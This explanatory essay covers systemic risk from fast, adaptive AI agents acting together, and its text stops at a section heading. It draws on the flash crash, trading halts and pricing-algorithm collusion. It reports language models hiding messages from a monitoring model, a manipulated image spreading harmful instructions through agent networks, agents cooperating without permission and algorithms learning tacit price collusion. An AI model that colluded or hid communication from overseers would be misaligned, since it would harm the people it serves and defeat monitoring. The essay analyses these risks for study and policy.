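# How fast, adaptive AI agents acting together could create systemic risk

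## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a program that picks a flight, pays for it and books another if the airline cancels is an agent, while one that only lists flights is not. Most research on AI safety has studied a single system and the person it serves. A smaller body of work, which draws on economics and the study of complex systems, examines how many agents with different owners interact. It focuses mainly on systemic risk, which is the risk that a whole market or institution fails through the links among its parts, even if each part works as designed. In a bank run, for example, each depositor acts sensibly by withdrawing money, but the withdrawals together cause the bank to fail.

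### The six steps

The case for expecting such failures from AI agents runs as follows.

1. Agents act faster than people can check what they do.
2. Agents are adaptive, meaning that they change their behaviour in response to results or to what other agents do, as a driver changes her route when the usual road jams.
3. By adjusting to one another, agents can end up jointly serving an aim that nobody chose.
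4. Links between firms, such as common suppliers and common markets, spread the pattern.
5. People and institutions adjust their own habits and rules to it.
6. The pattern then becomes hard to reverse.

Speed, adaptation and links between firms already exist in share trading, and all three played a part in the flash crash of May 2010. For agents that run on language models, they are partly forecasts. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare and wrote that most of the risks on their list had not yet emerged. Researchers have watched small groups of programs settle on aims that nobody gave them, but a whole institution doing so is a forecast. People commonly adjust to the software around them, but the claim that they will adjust so far that they cannot go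 back is the most speculative of the six.

An aim "that nobody chose" is a misaligned objective, meaning one that a system or group of systems in effect pursues but that the people it serves would reject. Schools that are judged by exam results, for example, can drift into teaching little except the exam, though no parent or teacher asked for that. Hammond and colleagues called the discussion of such collective goals "necessarily quite speculative" and knew of no case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. They wrote this seventeen months before OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission in July 2026.

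Harm can occur even if not all six steps hold. A crash requires speed, adaptation and links, but it can be over before anyone has changed a habit. A slow drift into dependence requires hardly any speed. Evidence for one of these harms is therefore weak evidence for the other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also distinguishes sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout, from gradual erosion, such as polarisation on social media.

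### Speed and the oversight delay

Machine speed is a pace of action at which the effects build up before a person can notice, understand and intervene. How fast that is depends on the setting. A thief who uses a stolen card number to empty an account while its owner sleeps is operating at machine speed for that owner. In share trading, the fastest programs react within microseconds, so nobody can step in between one order and the next. An agent that runs on a language model may take seconds or minutes over each action, because it has to write out text and wait for other software to respond. One person could follow one such agent but not several hundred overnight, so machine speed here is a matter of minutes or hours.

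The oversight delay is the time from the start of a harmful process to the first effective human intervention. When a pipe bursts in an empty house, it is the time until a neighbour finds the stopcock. A simple sum gives the number of actions that happen in the meantime:

unseen actions = number of agents × actions per hour × oversight delay in hours

Take 200 office agents that each carry out 30 actions an hour, and a supervisor who steps in after 4 hours. That makes 200 × 30 × 4 = 24,000 actions. Now take 50 trading programs that each send 1,000 orders a second, and a halt after 5 seconds: 250,000 orders. The trading programs look far more dangerous until the office agents' fault begins on a Friday evening and nobody looks for 60 hours. Then the slow agents reach 360,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

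The sum counts actions, most of which may be harmless, so it can exaggerate the danger. It can also understate the danger because it leaves out feedback loops, which are processes whose output returns as their input. A reinforcing loop enlarges a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound gets louder and louder, while a damping loop reduces a change, as a thermostat does. If one of the 200 office agents picks up a faulty instruction, and every agent with the fault passes it to one new agent every 20 minutes, the number of faulty agents doubles each time. All 200 have the fault after eight doublings, or 2 hours and 40 minutes, well before the supervisor arrives. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024), in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through simulated networks of up to a million agents. The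 number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size; with perfect doubling, reaching a million agents takes twenty rounds.

One remedy is to automate the first response. A circuit breaker, for example, is a rule that automatically halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast. Fair Observer's *The Millisecond Meridian* (2026), an opinion article, argues for more "friction" of this sort in financial markets.

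A short delay does not guarantee control, though. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues note that its operators had a minute to override it but chose to trust it. Slowing the system down would not have helped, because the operators had no reason to doubt it.

### Two ways of adapting

Much of the research on adaptive agents uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. Imagine an ice-cream stall whose software sets a price every morning. The situation, *s*, is the price that the rival stall charged yesterday. The action, *a*, is today's price. *Q(s, a)* is the software's current estimate of what that price is worth in that situation, counting later days as well as today. After each day the software corrects the estimate:

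new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the day's profit, *s′* is the next morning's situation, and max *Q(s′, a′)* is the highest estimate among the prices the stall can choose then. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one day's experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts relative to today's.

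Suppose the rival charged €3 yesterday, and the estimate for answering with €3 is 20. The stall charges €3 and earns 5. The best estimate for the next morning is 22, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The day's result implies a value of 5 + 0.9 × 22 = 24.8, which is 4.8 more than the old estimate. The software adds a tenth of the difference, so the new estimate is 20.48. It repeats this thousands of times, occasionally trying a random price in case it is better.

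Under modest conditions, this procedure is certain to find the best policy for a single learner in a stable world. That is no longer certain once the rival stall runs the same software, because the profit *r* and the next situation *s′* now depend on the rival's habits, which change as the rival learns. Each program's learning therefore keeps changing the best policy for the other. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that the same rule can then make learners cycle without ever settling, even if nothing in their software has changed or broken.

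An agent that runs on a language model usually adapts in another way. Its internal numbers stay fixed while it works, and it responds to the text in its prompt. If the prompt contains a rival's prices for the past week and an instruction to maximise profit, the agent may conclude in a single reply, without thousands of trials, that a price cut would start a price war. It can also change course after one message from another agent, which a Q-learner cannot read. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) adds that, unlike older rule-following systems, such an agent does not always produce the same output from the same input, so people find it hard to predict what it will do. Any result about Q-learners, alarming or reassuring, therefore needs a fresh test before it is applied to language models.

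### Acting together

Coordination means that agents' actions fit together because each responds to the others, with or without communication. Two friends who phone each other to settle on a café coordinate explicitly. Two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor and each step to their own right coordinate tacitly, because each watches what the other does but they exchange no message. When people on a street all open umbrellas at the same moment, their behaviour is correlated rather than coordinated, because they are responding to the rain and not to each other.

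A rough test for telling these apart is to consider what happens without the other people or the phone. Someone alone in the rain would still put up an umbrella. Without the phone, the friends would fail to meet, but the strangers in the corridor would manage as before. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cutting the channel between agents can stop explicit coordination but not correlated behaviour, for which the obvious remedy is variety among the agents.

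In practice, one kind of behaviour can turn into another. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes how financial institutions buy AI systems from the same few suppliers, train them on overlapping data and update them at similar times, so that many systems reach the same conclusion at almost the same moment. Their behaviour is then correlated, but once one system acts, others may treat the action as confirmation and follow, which means they are also responding to one another. The Centre adds that the authorities can do nothing to prevent this. That seems too strong, because Hammond and colleagues suggest, among other measures, that regulators could make firms stagger their model updates.

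Tacit collusion, the case that worries economists most, means keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. For example, two petrol stations across the road from each other may both keep their prices high because each owner knows the other would quickly match a cut. Hammond and colleagues warn that the line between tacit and explicit collusion may blur for AI systems, because agents can pass information in forms that people would not recognise as a message. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language models in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation among the field's open problems.

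### Why a bad pattern can last

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Some equilibria are bad for everybody in them. In an invented example, two delivery companies, A and B, use agents to bid for loads. Each company can either have a dispatcher approve every bid or let its agent bid without approval. Approval prevents expensive mistakes, but an agent that doesn't have to wait for it gets to the good loads first. In each cell of the table, the first number is company A's profit and the second is company B's.

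| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A drops approval** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both companies keep approval, a company that drops it alone lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. If both have dropped it, a company that brings it back alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. Both situations are therefore equilibria, but the second is worse for both companies.

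The table also shows strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive to each participant as more of the others take it. At a concert, people have more reason to stand once the row in front stands, and soon everybody is standing with no better view than before. Company A loses 1 by dropping approval if B keeps it, and gains 2 if B drops it too. If A thinks B will drop approval with probability *p*, A's expected gain from dropping it is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* exceeds one third. A can therefore expect to gain from dropping approval even when it thinks B will probably keep it.

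How the companies could return to the better outcome depends on one number in the table, the 3. With the payoffs shown, they could agree to bring the dispatchers back, and neither would have a reason to cheat. If the 3 were a 5, each company would do better without approval whatever the other did, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over those with a human in the loop, but they do not say how large it is, and much of the argument's strength depends on its size.

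Entrenchment is when a pattern persists because each participant would be worse off departing from it or because nobody can correct it any longer. A group of friends stays on a messaging app they all dislike because whoever leaves first misses the messages. A firm keeps an old payroll program because the last person who understood it has retired. The companies in the table are stuck for the same reason as the friends. If they have also let their dispatchers go, they no longer have the people to correct the pattern, and an agreement to change it would not be enough.

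AI agents might create systemic risk through co-evolution, in which AI systems and human behaviour or institutions change in response to each other over repeated rounds. For example, website owners write pages to rank highly in a search engine, the engine's designers change the ranking to counter this, and the owners rewrite their pages, which leads to a kind of web page that nobody planned.

### Who has made the case

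Different authors have made different parts of the argument. Hammond and colleagues give the fullest account of how interacting agents can fail, and sort these failures by the agents' goals and what people want from them.

Miscoordination happens when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate. In one of the report's experiments, one version of GPT-3.5 had learned from American driving rules to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another had learned from Indian rules to pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and according to the report, this type of failure should become rarer as agents get better at communicating.

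Conflict arises among agents whose goals only partly overlap. Law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the report gives the example of a personal assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but empty, and better agents would make the problem worse.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The report cites Motwani and colleagues (2024), who asked language models to hide messages in harmless-looking text while another model watched. GPT-4 got its messages through undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. The experiment is evidence that the models can hide messages, but it doesn't show whether agents would do so without being asked.

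Beneath these three types of failure the report sets seven risk factors, which can each contribute to any of them.

| Risk factor | What it covers | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not | The seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not |
| Network effects | A small change in agents or their links alters the whole group's behaviour | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again; correct answers about their content fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
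| Selection pressures | Training and customers' choices favour some traits over others | Agents that developers choose for beating rivals may become more deceptive or aggressive |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another produce loops, cycles or chaos | Two simple pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they make threats that nobody can withdraw | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system guaranteed a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated |
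| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | A termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents together open new ways to attack | Two models in combination produced vulnerable computer code in 43% of attempts, and single models in under 3% |

Some rows have much stronger evidence than others. The textbook did reach that price, while the termites are an analogy. As Hammond and colleagues say, the list deliberately leaves out nearly all the benefits of having many agents.

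Darius and colleagues start from the Hammond report and ask more narrowly how harm to a whole system emerges. They call behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of the parts and nobody can deduce it from the parts alone. They use a classification by the computer scientist Jochen Fromm and identify one type of emergence as the most likely source of systemic risk. In this type, the behaviour of the parts shapes the whole, the state of the whole feeds back to the parts, and all the feedback is reinforcing. If there is also damping feedback, the system can settle. They add that feedback is necessary for emergence but does not guarantee it.

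Their main example is herding in a future electricity market. Trading programs treat a favourable forecast of renewable generation as a reason to buy, and the price rises a little. Other programs and human traders see the rise and buy too. Trade media then report the trend, which prompts more buying. (A forecast of plentiful wind should, if anything, make electricity cheaper, but the loop works with any signal that the programs treat as a reason to buy.) People take part in this loop as traders and journalists, so even the fast version of the argument is not only about machines. The example is a scenario, and Darius and colleagues measured none of it. They also grant that real trading agents may have sensible rules for when to exit, and that agents which sell in a boom and buy in a slump would dampen the swings, so the outcome depends on the mix of agents in the market.

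They also warn that agents may perform badly together if they cannot communicate enough. In an experiment they cite, two agents sent to collect items chased each other around instead of dividing up the area. Cutting the links between agents to prevent collusion may cause this kind of failure.

Financial regulators have discussed the risk from speed and similarity. According to The Next Web (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that agents with similar training could "amplify volatility in stress", too fast for any person to step in. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), discusses the risk of permanence. It lists the locking in of present values as a systemic risk of AI, and stresses that this can happen without any single system behaving badly.

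Others question whether adaptive agents would increase risk or reduce it. An opinion article in Advisor Perspectives (2026) discusses the research on collusion and manipulation, but also findings that AI agents might trade more rationally than people do, which would make bubbles less likely. The six steps don't rule this out, because adaptive agents can dampen price swings as well as enlarge them, for example by selling when prices are absurdly high.

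In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Jon Danielsson raises a different objection. He lists the usual worries about AI in finance, including firms that use the same models and markets that move too fast under stress, but argues that a list of triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk. In his view, the triggers all act on a few fundamental weaknesses, which deserve the attention. His objection also applies to the seven risk factors. Showing that a particular market is in danger requires explaining which link would fail, how the failure would reach the next firm, and why nothing along the way would dampen it.

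## The flash crash of May 2010 and the trading halts that followed

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators could reconstruct the trading almost second by second, so the crash is one of the best-documented cases of fast programs making a whole market fail. The records show which part of the market failed first and how the failure spread, but people still disagree about why.

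### How the crash unfolded

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the stock market as a whole or to insure against a fall. News about Greek government debt had made traders nervous all day, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. Their staffs published the main official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), almost five months later.

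At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. News reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

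The high-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they were willing to and began to sell as well. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Other buyers were leaving the market, and by 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

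At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard pauses trading if a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back where it had been before the fall.

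The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but some of the others traded at one cent. This was possible because of stub quotes. A firm required to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times could comply by offering to buy at a cent, assuming nobody would accept. Once the real buyers had left, automatic sell orders reached these offers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

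### Why the volume rule fed the fall

Limiting sales to 9% of trading volume is normally careful, because the seller goes slowly when the market is quiet and can sell more without being noticed when many people are trading. The rule only works if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders reselling the same contracts to each other, so it was a poor guide to how many people wanted to own them.

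The program and the fast traders formed a reinforcing loop. The program sold contracts, fast traders bought and resold them, the reselling raised trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

A simplified calculation shows how strong it can be. Suppose that everyone else trades *B* contracts a minute whatever happens, and that fast traders resell each contract from the program *k* times within the minute. If *V* is the total volume in one minute, the program sells 0.09 × *V* contracts in the next, and

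next minute's volume = *B* + 0.09 × (1 + *k*) × *V*

With *B* at 10,000, the volume settles at the following levels (all the figures are invented):

| Resales of each contract (*k*) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 | 38 minutes |
| 8 | 52,632 | 4,737 | 16 minutes |

Above about ten resales, 0.09 × (1 + *k*) exceeds 1, and volume grows every minute until the order is complete or something else stops it. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute. At 9% of volume, that implies total trading of about 30,000 contracts a minute. Some of that trading came from frightened investors and arbitrageurs, so the loop accounts for only part of the pace.

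The program also lacked a damping loop. It had no minimum price, which would have stopped the selling if the market fell too far, and no fixed timetable, which would have kept it from selling faster when others traded more. The same company had sold a similar number of contracts on an earlier occasion, using manual trading and programs that also considered price and time. On that occasion, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

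### What the trading records show

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, published in its final form in 2017, is the most detailed study of the fast traders. It uses the CFTC's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which has a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They based the groups on trading in the three days before the crash, so the crash itself could not affect them.

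The 16 accounts were responsible for about 34% of trading on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the 75,000 that the mutual fund company was selling. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors were buying. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of the excess, which fits the official account of how the selling spread to New York.

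Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. This relationship changed for market makers during the crash, but for high-frequency traders it was the same as on the three days before. High-frequency traders tended to buy just as prices rose and sell just as prices fell, as expected of traders who can react before slower ones have updated their offers.

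Unchanged behaviour can still do harm, although the finding has sometimes been used to defend high-frequency trading. Shortly before the pause, the 16 accounts quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices dropped sharply. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse. By 2014, they were saying that these traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. All three versions are compatible with programs that followed their usual rules in a market where those rules had become dangerous. The comparison shows only that holdings and prices moved together, because each can influence the other within the same second.

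### Who or what was to blame

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, rejected the idea that one order had caused the crash. In its reply to the regulators in October 2010, it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, that such orders were normal, and that the seller sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising again. The 1.3% figure is not very informative, because the selling took 20 minutes, not a whole day. The point about the recovery is stronger, because if the program was still selling as prices rose, its sales alone cannot explain the fall. The shortage of buyers at 2:45 must also be part of the explanation.

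Nanex, a company that sells market data, blamed the crash on delays in price feeds and a flood of quotes that overloaded the exchanges' systems. It also argued that the sell program had not pushed the price down, because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. A 2016 study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that about half of the seller's orders were market orders, which sell at once at whatever price is available. That undermines Nanex's argument about the sell program but not its complaint about delays. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite a study by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara that found signs of unusually one-sided trading hours before the crash.

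In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, partly over his trading on the day of the crash. Sarao had used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. A large false offer to sell makes other traders think the price is about to fall, so they lower their own prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply. The CFTC said that on 6 May his false orders put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market and made up 20% to 29% of all visible E-mini sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

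His conviction doesn't settle what caused the crash. He switched off the program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when nothing dramatic happened. He probably weakened an already weak market. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and that view still fits the evidence best. This matters for AI agents because it is hard to prevent a failure by inspecting each program if the danger comes from the combination of a normal order, ordinary fast trading and nervous investors.

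### Crashes that last less than a second

The events of 6 May unfolded over minutes, slowly enough for a very alert person to watch them happen. Shorter crashes are much more common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 sudden falls and jumps in individual American share prices between 2006 and 2011, or roughly 14 per trading day across the whole market. They included an event only if the price moved at least ten times in the same direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

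Johnson and colleagues argue that markets behave differently at speeds too fast for people to take part. The sizes of price moves lasting longer than about a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size of a move always makes it rarer by the same factor. When they included shorter moves, the sizes no longer fit that pattern. They point out that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, so people can have little influence on price moves faster than that.

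Their explanation, which they set out in an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), is a model of crowding. Each of *N* agents has a few strategies for predicting the next price movement from the last *m* movements, and uses whichever has recently worked best. The model contains 2^(*m*+1) meaningfully different strategies. What matters is the number of strategies per agent:

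η = 2^(*m*+1) / *N*

If η is above 1, there are more strategies than agents, so few agents use the same one and their orders largely cancel out. If η is below 1, many agents crowd into the same strategy and buy or sell together. Very fast programs have to be simple and can use little past information, so *m* and η are small. With 1,000 agents and *m* = 3, there are only 16 strategies, and the paper's formula gives typical price swings of at least 144 units. With *m* = 13, there are 16,384 strategies and the swings are about 31 units. The model's agents adapt by changing strategy in response to results, and they crash the price without communicating or intending to.

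Johnson and colleagues did not know who had made the trades, however, so they could not check whether real programs were crowding in this way. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) offer a simpler explanation. They used nearly the same definition to study 5,140 events from four of the most volatile months in the period, and traced most of them to the rules for sending an order to several exchanges.

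American shares trade on many exchanges at once. A rule requires traders to respect the best price on each exchange, but not the next-best prices behind it. Suppose that exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $10.00. Exchange B also has buyers for 5,000 shares at $9.99, while A has only a few small buy orders at prices down to $9.80. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares can send 100 to B and the other 900 to A. This satisfies the rule because the 100 shares fill the order at B's best price. On A, the 900 shares use up one buy order after another until the price has "crashed" by 2% to $9.80, although B still had plenty of buyers at $9.99.

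The usual tool for this is an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange carries out at once without checking for better prices elsewhere. Golub and colleagues attributed 67.85% of the events to such orders and 4.64% to exchanges' own automatic routing. They could not classify the remaining 27.51%. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were sweep orders.

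Johnson and colleagues had argued against explanations based on regulation, because upward jumps were about as common as crashes and a faulty rule about falling prices would produce only crashes. That objection doesn't apply to this explanation, since a large buy order can sweep up through the offers on one exchange in the same way. If Golub and colleagues are right, about two thirds of the events in their sample needed no group of interacting programs. The count of 18,520 is therefore weak evidence that machines destabilise each other, but good evidence that prices can move too fast for people. Golub and colleagues still suspect that high-frequency traders sent the orders, because ordinary investors cannot use this type. They also found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from an average of 0.24% to 0.58% in the minute after an event, so even a very short crash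 made trading more expensive for others.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events in different years and found that liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price) was the dominant factor. This agrees with the evidence from 6 May, when buy orders had almost vanished before the worst of the fall.

### How halts and price bands work

American exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 never reached its lowest threshold, a 10% drop in the Dow Jones index. Since 2013, the thresholds have been based on falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% halted the market four times in March 2020, at the start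 of the pandemic.

For individual shares, the regulators first approved a simple five-minute pause after a price move of 10%. From 2013 they replaced it with a rule called limit up/limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band. The middle of the band is the average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the limits are 5% above and below it:

lower limit = average price × 0.95

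upper limit = average price × 1.05

If a share has traded at an average of $40.00, nobody can trade it below $38.00 or above $42.00. When the best offer to sell falls to $38.00, traders have 15 seconds to buy the shares on offer or withdraw them. Otherwise trading in the share stops for five minutes. This rule prevents sales at one cent, as happened on 6 May. But the limits move with the average. If it falls to $39.40, they become $37.43 and $41.37, so a share can still lose most of its value in a day if it falls slowly enough.

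The rule is a damping loop that works without a human decision. The five-second pause in 2010 worked the same way. It was too short for most people to understand what was happening, but it gave other programs time to enter new orders. Prices recovered immediately afterwards, which suggests the pause helped, but a single event cannot show what would have happened without it. The regulators noted that the same safeguard had stopped E-mini trading several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

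### Too many halts at once

The new rules had their hardest test on 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had fallen sharply overnight, and the Dow lost more than 1,000 points within minutes of opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds that day.

Most of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and themselves trade on an exchange. If a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it owns, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell those shares, which brings the prices back together. On the morning of 24 August, many shares opened late or stopped trading, so arbitrageurs could not work out what the funds were worth or protect themselves by selling the shares. Many arbitrageurs stopped trading the funds, and some of those funds fell by 30% or more, much further than the shares they owned.

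The price bands then slowed the recovery. A fund that reopened far too low got a new band around that price, and when buyers returned, the price rose quickly to the upper limit and trading stopped again. Some funds went through several halts in a row, even though the bands at the time were twice as wide as usual in the first 15 minutes of the day. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt.

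By May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange already slowed trading in a share whose price moved too far. The preliminary findings of the CFTC and SEC record a dispute over whether this calmed prices on 6 May or sent orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers. A halt in one market removes information and buyers from every market connected to it. Proposals to halt AI agents face the same problem if other firms depend on those agents' work.

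### One faulty program at Knight Capital

Speed can cause enormous losses even when programs don't interact. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, started using new software that a technician had forgotten to install on one of its eight servers. That server still contained an old trading function the firm had stopped using years before. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so the eighth server began to send orders without detecting that they had already been filled.

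According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was trying to carry out 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second, and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff made it worse because they didn't yet understand it. They removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made those run the old function too.

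Knight's oversight delay was longer than the whole flash crash, yet the market survived with little difficulty. The firm took most of the loss itself, and other investors had to rescue it within days. Better testing or a limit on the firm's total orders could have prevented the loss. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had no comparable fault to fix, because the sell program and the fast traders' programs worked as designed.

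That makes the flash crash the better example of systemic risk, but it lacks much of what the argument about AI agents predicts. Most of the programs followed fixed rules. The sell program adjusted its pace to the trading volume, but it used a formula that a person had chosen, and the high-frequency traders reacted to prices as they had on previous days. There is no sign that the programs learned from each other or settled on a shared aim. Prices also recovered the same afternoon, because traders could make money by buying at the low prices, and their buying pushed prices back up. A harmful pattern that was profitable for everyone who followed it would not correct itself in this way. Investors that learn from each other's trades might produce such a pattern, but researchers have so far studied this mainly in simulations.

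## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Competition normally brings high prices down, much as bargain hunters brought low prices back up on 6 May 2010. If two shops overcharge, either can win customers by charging a little less. This correction fails under tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, partly because human sellers seemed to find it very hard to collude without them. Researchers have repeatedly seen simple learning programs keep prices high in simulations, though they disagree about how the programs do it.

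### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. Each seller used a Q-learning program, and in every round the two programs simultaneously chose from 15 prices. Each program based its choice on the pair of prices from the previous round. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, so each program had to learn 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price it could choose after each pair. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, could not send messages, and were not told to cooperate.

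At first the programs picked prices at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice in round *t* was e^(−0.000004*t*), which is 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. By the end, each program almost always chose the price with the highest estimate.

The customers followed a formula that economists often use for real industries. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and give the numbers. If the sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

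e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 stands for people who buy from neither seller. The amounts can be read as euros, with 1,000 possible customers per round. Each item costs €1 to make. The competitive benchmark is €1.47. If both sellers charge that, each earns €223, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price. A single owner of both businesses would charge about €1.92 and earn €337 from each. The programs chose from 15 prices, from €1.43 to €1.97, so they could go below the competitive price and above the single owner's price.

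Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If both programs charge €1.78, as they quite often did, each earns €323, and Δ is (323 − 223) / (337 − 223), or about 0.88. Δ averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, and the average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. With two sellers, it was still 0.71 when one's costs were a quarter of the other's. The worst disruption came from a competitor that repeatedly entered and left the market at random, which pushed Δ below 0.60.

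### Why undercutting stops paying

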